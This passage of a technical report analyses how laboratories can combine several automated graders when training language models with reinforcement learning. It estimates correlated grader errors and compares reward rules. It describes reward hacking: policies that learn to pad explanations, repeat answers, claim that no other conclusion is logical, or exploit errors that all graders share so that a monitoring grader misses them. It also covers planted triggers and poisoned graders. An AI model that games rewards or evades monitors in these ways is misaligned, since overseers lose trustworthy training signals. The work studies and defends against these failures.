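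The bugs were also in a different kind of code. Csmith deliberately tests how compilers transform a program, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is poor at finding failures to follow details of the C standard. Most of the maths graders' known errors are in how they read an answer, which is much closer to the specification, and two builders are more likely to make the same mistake there.

The method behind Csmith is easier to transfer than the result. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets compilers choose among options in 52 others. A program that depends on any of these can produce different outputs when compiled by two correct compilers. Csmith avoids generating such programs, so a difference in output almost always means a bug. A laboratory can do the same by first comparing graders on outputs that the specification clearly covers. It can keep ambiguous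 outputs in a separate set and use them to find gaps in the specification.

Comparing versions also helped with reactor software. According to Knight's report, Gmeiner and Voges automatically compared two versions of a protection system after finishing all their other checks and found 18 more errors, about 14% of all those the project detected.

### Estimating the errors that both graders share

A high rate of agreement doesn't show that either grader is accurate. *OSReward* (2026) compares language-model judges with the human-written graders of existing benchmarks for computer-using agents. The best judges reached nearly 90% agreement on mobile tasks but much less on desktop tasks. Since the benchmarks' own graders make mistakes, the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than these figures.

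Disagreements alone can't supply a grader's error rate. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a test set of 168 cases on which math-verify and an o3 judge disagreed. This is a good way to find hard cases, but a grader will look much worse on them than on ordinary outputs. The set also excludes any case where both original graders made the same error.

To estimate how much two graders' failures overlap, a laboratory needs people to check some of the graders' agreements as well as their disagreements. Suppose the graders score 100,000 rollouts and disagree on 1,000. People check 200 of the disagreements, chosen at random, and find the first grader wrong in 80 and the second wrong in 120, which scales up to 400 errors by the first grader alone and 600 by the second alone. People also check 1,000 of the 99,000 agreements and find two on which both graders are wrong, which scales up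 to 198 joint errors.

| | Estimated errors | Share of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| First grader, including joint errors | 598 | 0.00598 |
| Second grader, including joint errors | 798 | 0.00798 |
| Both | 198 | 0.00198 |

With these shares, phi comes to about 0.28. If the failures were independent, only about five joint errors would be expected.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two cases. Even if the disagreement figures are exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the number of joint errors runs from about 24 to 710, which corresponds to a phi between roughly 0.04 and 0.59. If there were no joint errors among the 1,000 agreements, there could still be about 300 overall.

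Checking more of the agreements that are likely to be wrong can narrow the range. Joint errors are more likely where the graders extracted different answers, where the task has an unusual answer format, or where a third grader disagrees with both. People can settle a larger share of those cases and then weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its size. They still need to check some ordinary-looking agreements, since otherwise they would find only the shared errors they had thought to look for.

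It is best to make this estimate before repairing anything. Each repair that removes a disagreement raises the agreement rate but leaves the graders' shared errors in place. In the example, fixing every individual error would raise the agreement rate from 99% to 100% and leave about 198 joint errors. Brilliant and Knight made this point about an earlier analysis, which had assumed that two versions are more likely to disagree than to fail identically. That may be true at the start of comparison testing, but after enough repairs, most of the remaining failures are identical.

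## Combining several graders during training

Fixing the disagreements found in a comparison removes errors that only one grader makes. Once training begins, the laboratory needs a rule that turns several verdicts into one reward. It has four main choices:

- Reward a rollout only if every grader accepts it.
- Reward it if a majority accepts it.
- Let one grader set the reward and use another to raise an alarm when it disagrees.
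- Let one grader set the reward on most steps and switch to another on a sample of steps.

No published study appears to have tried any of these methods with separately rebuilt graders during training. Ron and colleagues measured how well voting works across programs written by coding agents, but they didn't train a model on the results. The closest evidence comes from graders with planted errors, panels of language models and older work on reward models.

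### What each rule does to the error rates

Suppose two graders each accept 5% of wrong outputs and reject 10% of right ones, and phi is 0.4 for both kinds of error, close to the average for Kohli's nine judges. For two graders with the same error rate p, the definition of phi gives

P(both err) = p² + phi × p(1 − p).

If both graders have to accept an output, 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.15% of wrong outputs still earn a reward, compared with 0.25% if the graders' errors were independent. Both graders reject 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.6% of correct outputs. Since one rejection is enough to block the reward, the rate of false rejects rises from 10% to 10% + 10% − 4.6% = 15.4%.

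The table compares this rule with others. The last column is the gap in average reward between right and wrong outputs, which determines how fast the policy learns when errors are random.

| Rule | False accepts | False rejects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 5% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Both must accept | 2.15% | 15.4% | 0.82 |
| Either may accept | 7.85% | 4.6% | 0.88 |
| Majority of three | 2.3% to 4.6% | 5.2% to 9.6% | 0.86 to 0.92 |
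| Discard if the two disagree | 2.3% of those kept | 5.2% of those kept | 0.93 |

Phi doesn't determine how often three graders err together, so the majority row gives the range possible under Eckhardt and Lee's model. The last rule discards 5.7% of wrong outputs and 10.8% of right ones.

If errors are random, requiring both graders to accept makes learning slightly slower than using one. The rule is worthwhile only if false accepts do more harm than false rejects, and the evidence on that is mixed for random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a coding study in which, at the same gap of 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on school maths in which false rejects did more damage. The case for requiring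 both is stronger when errors are exploitable, because the policy can learn to produce more of the outputs that earn false accepts.

The "either" rule already has some use in training. TinyV, a small model described by Gupta and Joshi, checks only the outputs that a rule-based grader rejects, and it improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points. The rule corrects false rejects, but it also rewards a policy that can fool either grader.

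A grader whose rejections are more reliable than its acceptances, such as a set of unit tests, is best used as a veto. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training with such graders.

### What to do with a disputed rollout

In a group of eight rollouts, suppose both graders accept two, both refuse five, and they disagree about one. The effect of the disputed rollout on a GRPO update depends on the reward it receives:

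| Reward for the disputed rollout | Push on it | Push on each accepted rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 0.5, the average verdict | +0.44 | +1.60 |
| 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Left out of the group | None | +1.58 |

When two graders disagree about an output, averaging their verdicts gives it half a reward, which still encourages it because the group's average is only 0.31. On a harder task, where both graders reject the other seven outputs, the disputed one gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.5 or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Averaging therefore gives no protection on tasks where only an exploit earns a reward. Some variants of GRPO skip the division, so half the reward gives half the advantage.

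Giving disputed rollouts a 0 makes more sense early in training than later. With the error rates above, if the policy solves 20% of tasks, about 68% of disputed outputs are wrong. If it solves 80%, only about 12% are wrong, so the rule mostly gives a 0 to correct outputs.

Excluding disputed rollouts avoids that punishment, but then the policy is not penalized for fooling one grader. It can also remove a whole subject from training. For example, if one grader rejects every answer written as a set, the policy never gets a reward for a correct set.

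Some tasks are better removed from the training pool. Du and colleagues found that in 2.5% of cases the grader had applied the reference repair itself, which made the reward meaningless, and they removed the affected tasks. If the graders disagree about most rollouts of a task, a laboratory could likewise remove it until someone finds the cause. If disagreements suddenly appear across a whole batch, it is safer to skip the update and check the harness first, because a changed library or failed service could easily be the cause.

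### Why training finds the errors that graders share

In the example, the first grader alone accepts 2.85% of the wrong outputs, the second alone accepts another 2.85%, and both accept 2.15%. If both must accept, only the last group of wrong outputs is rewarded, so training pushes the policy towards those outputs.

If training makes those outputs ten times as common relative to the other wrong ones, they make up 18% of all wrong outputs. Each grader's rate of false accepts rises from 5% to about 20%, and phi for false accepts rises from 0.4 to 0.85, even though neither grader has changed. A correlation measured before training therefore understates the correlation after training. A majority vote has the same weakness, except that a wrong output needs to be accepted by only two of the three graders.

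If the first grader sets the reward and the second is used only for monitoring, wrong outputs that the first grader accepts are rewarded even when the second rejects them. If all outputs that fool the first grader become ten times as common, the graders' disagreement rate on wrong outputs rises from 5.7% to 22%. Monitoring therefore lets some bad rewards through, but the policy's exploitation of the first grader becomes easier to detect as it grows. If the second grader can veto rewards instead, it immediately blocks those for outputs it rejects, but the policy may then shift to errors that both graders accept, which cause no disagreement.

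*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a similar arrangement, with one language model as the training grader and a separate panel whose scores didn't affect the reward. When the small model GPT-4o-mini was the grader, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and levelled off. A stronger grader reduced the exploitation but didn't end it.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed a simpler kind of selection, in which a system generates K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from several judges. They split the judges' errors into a part that all the judges share and a part that differs between them. Averaging reduces only the part that differs, which is also the only part that disagreement measures. They proved that the judges' scores alone can't reveal the shared part.

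Apart from any constant bias, their upper limit on how far the winning score overstates the answer's quality grows with √(log K), so going from 8 candidates to 8,192 roughly doubles it. The same problem can arise if a laboratory runs training several times and keeps the run with the fewest disagreements, because that run may have found more of the shared errors.

Afrin and Shihab also compared six selection rules on maths problems, using five judges and 32 candidates per problem. Ranking candidates by their average score selected a right answer on 10.0% of problems, compared with 10.8% when ranking them by their lowest score and 7.5% when using the best single judge. About 37% of the problems had a right answer among the candidates. None of the other rules was reliably better than averaging.

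### What happened with ensembles of reward models

Researchers had already tried combining reward models, which are language models trained on people's preferences to give an output a numerical score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three rules from that work: use the average score, use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty from the average when the scores vary. If graders only accept or reject, using the lowest score means requiring every grader to accept.

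In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether more varied reward models resist exploitation better. They trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each version five times. This produced 25 reward models for each task and size, all about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when the researchers trained a policy against one of them, the models' scores for the policy's outputs increasingly diverged, especially between models fine-tuned from different versions of T5. This supports using a second grader to detect when a policy is exploiting the first.

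Combining reward models also helped. On one summarisation task, the summaries selected by a single reward model beat those of the untreated policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble fine-tuned from one original version raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five original versions raised it to 90%. Using the ensemble's lowest score was generally worse than other ways of combining the scores.

Some exploits worked on every reward model in the ensemble. About 8% of the answers in one preference dataset were in list form, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were. On another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training led the policy to produce outputs unlike the reward models' training data, and that all the reward models made the same mistake on them.

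Later theory supports this account. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that adding reward models with unbiased errors brings the trained policy closer to the best achievable one. If the models share a bias, training converges on a policy that fits the biased average. Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that ensembles require. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that share most of one network or merge several models into one. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' results, sharing more of the network may also make the models' errors more alike.

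Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ran the closest test inside a more recent training method. They trained a small model on school maths without an answer key, using a language model's estimate of the probability that each answer was right. Accuracy rose above 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its answer or state that no other conclusion was logical.

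They then averaged the judgments of four evaluators, one of which was the policy itself. The reward curve became smoother, but the late collapse still happened. This is discouraging for panels of language models, although the experiment didn't test requiring all four evaluators to approve. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of problems largely prevented the collapse. A maths grader made of ordinary code wouldn't mark an answer correct because the response asserts that it is, but it could have the same parsing error as another grader.

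### What experiments with a trusted grader show

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) explains why the trigger "python" did much more damage than "Certainly" in the arithmetic tasks described earlier. One model learned to write code and invent the result when the trigger was "python", which made it worse at arithmetic, whereas with "Certainly" it mostly added the word to correct reasoning.

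Another experiment shows that lowering the rate of false accepts can make training worse. The grader accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept wrong answers within that distance on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned rewards, but final performance was worse, especially for one of the two models, probably because the grader now rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

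Two combined graders could produce the same effect. Suppose one accepts answers that are slightly too high or too low, and the other wrongly accepts only those that are too high. Requiring both to accept removes the low errors but leaves a steady reward for answers that are too high.

The sampling rule resembles their test of an always-right grader. When that grader scored one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required it to score every second step. The trigger usually survived because the policy learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty grader then accepted every rollout, so its steps provided no training signal and the policy learned only from the steps scored by the always-right grader. In a 500-step run where that grader scores one step in ten, the policy learns from only 50 steps.

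If a rebuilt grader were used on the same schedule, the policy would probably learn to satisfy both graders, including with wrong answers that both accept. Sampling therefore wouldn't avoid the shared errors, and on most steps it would also reward wrong answers that only the first grader accepts.

Arunkumar and colleagues give an example of two different graders with the same weakness. Their policy explained why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request, and an exact grader checked which of ten features mattered. One faulty grader checked whether the features cited in the explanation were enough to determine the decision, and the other checked whether the explanation included the relevant features. Neither penalised irrelevant features, so training against either taught the policy to pad its explanations. The final score from the first faulty grader was 0.940, while the true score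 fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The final score from the second was 0.974, when the true score was 0.692.

The researchers didn't combine these two graders, but requiring both to approve would presumably still have rewarded padding. They did develop a check to run before training, which measures how often a grader prefers the worse of two outputs and whether it generally scores too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, this check predicted the kind of damage, though not its size. A laboratory could apply it to the combined reward, using padded or contradictory outputs, instead of checking each grader separately.

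Moya and colleagues explain when reward can rise while performance falls. If the grader accepts 60% of outputs and 30% of those are wrong, the policy is right 42% of the time. If acceptance rises to 80% but half the accepted outputs are wrong, the policy is right only 40% of the time. In their model, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong tends to grow because wrong outputs that are already common have more influence on the update, and because changes that make right answers more likely can also favour wrong answers that the grader accepts.

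In the simulations, performance depended on how many of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, performance improved throughout. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start. In the two-grader example, if the policy initially solves 20% of tasks, requiring both graders to accept cuts the wrong share of rewarded outputs from 18% to 9%. The thresholds will differ in real training, but this suggests that combining even correlated graders could make a significant difference at the start.

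Moya and colleagues also trained a language model to replace digits, using a grader that checked only the last two. With ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. Correctness rose to 95.2% when they revealed the true labels of a random quarter of accepted outputs and used those labels to make the wrong ones less likely. A second grader could supply some of those labels, but not for wrong outputs that it also accepts. Any fixed rule for combining graders is itself a larger grader, so their proof that training records can't reveal accepted errors also applies to the errors the combined grader accepts.

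*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. However, it studies whether a grader's overall agreement with a better grader predicts performance, not which errors cause which outcomes. Gupta and Joshi reconcile most such conflicts by separating random errors from systematic ones. They found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false accepts inside reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

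### When one grader misjudges a whole group

A grader's errors can also cluster among the rollouts for one task. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, collected eight answers to each of 24,998 maths problems from a small model. One grader's errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. By the effective-number formula, the eight rollouts were equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70 independent samples. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and percent signs, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.66 for intervals and ordered lists.

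Xin warns that some of this correlation may come from differences in difficulty between problems. If a grader made no errors on half the tasks and had an independent 50% chance of error on each rollout for the rest, the correlation within groups would still be 0.33. Xin calculated the correlation from rule-based verdicts and answer keys rather than human labels, so it may also partly reflect whether the policy solved each problem.

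Adding graders to a majority vote can help with this clustering, although Xin claims that it doesn't help at all because the correlation is within the group of rollouts and not between graders. If one grader rejects all eight rollouts because it can't read intervals, another that can read them will expose all eight errors.

Xin's accuracy figures support this. On intervals and ordered lists, an exact text match agreed with human labels 63.5% of the time, and a looser text match agreed 96.0% of the time. Even if the strict grader also made every error the looser one made, comparing them would expose at least 89% of the strict grader's errors. For fractions, the minimum is 83%. These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary training, because Xin selected the sample partly by whether the graders agreed.

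A second grader doesn't help if it mishandles the same kind of answer as the first. Both text-matching graders were right on 83.8% of answers that ended in a full stop, perhaps because neither removed the full stop. Generating more rollouts for the same task wouldn't fix this shared error either.

Clustered grading errors aren't always harmful. If a grader wrongly rejects all eight rollouts in a group, the rewards are equal and every rollout's normalized advantage is zero. If it wrongly accepts one of eight incorrect rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. This may help explain a result in Gupta and Joshi's survey, where flipping all rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

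### Running cost

The main drawback of adding a second maths grader made of ordinary code is the wait for slow verdicts. If all 8,192 rollouts used the full one-second limit, 256 processor cores would take 32 seconds to grade them, but most verdicts should take much less time. In coding tasks, a second grader may have to run each program again in another sealed environment, which can take much more computation.

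If both graders must accept an output, the second needs to run only on outputs that the first accepts. In the example where the policy solves 20% of tasks, that is 22% of rollouts. This reduces computation, but the laboratory can no longer identify right answers that only the first grader rejects.

Language-model graders add more to training time. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, which checks only rejected outputs, added 6% to the time per training step. Another system that combined rules with a model added 25.7% to training time and improved results by 2.3 points. With such graders, running the second one on only some rollouts can save a useful amount of time. Choosing those rollouts at random within each step is better than leaving whole steps unchecked, since an exploit can spread quickly.

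### Choosing a rule

If two graders are inexpensive, a reasonable way to start is to run both on every rollout, reward only the rollouts both accept, and leave disputed ones out of the update until someone has examined a sample. If many in the sample are wrong in the same way, the laboratory can start giving rollouts with that error a reward of 0.

Requiring both graders to accept an answer stops one poisoned grader from getting a wrong answer rewarded by itself, but that grader can still influence training through its rejections. Suppose it rejects right answers unless they contain a particular phrase. If disputed rollouts receive a 0, only right answers with the phrase earn a reward, so the policy learns to include the phrase, just as one policy learned to answer in Chinese when its grader rejected English. Leaving disputed rollouts out of training only weakens this pressure, because answers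 with the phrase still earn rewards. A majority vote of three graders can overrule the poisoned one if the other two are right.

A laboratory can instead keep a third grader out of the reward and use it to detect errors that the other two share. In the example with phi = 0.4, it would initially detect between 4% and 57% of their shared false accepts, depending on how often all three fail together. Because this range is so wide, the laboratory would need to measure the detection rate on labelled outputs before relying on the third grader.

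Researchers could test these choices using Arunkumar and colleagues' exact grader. Separate builders would each write an imperfect grader for the same task. Researchers would then train a policy under each combination rule and use the exact grader to track the imperfect graders' shared errors at every step. This would show how quickly phi rises during training and whether the benefit of a second grader lasts.
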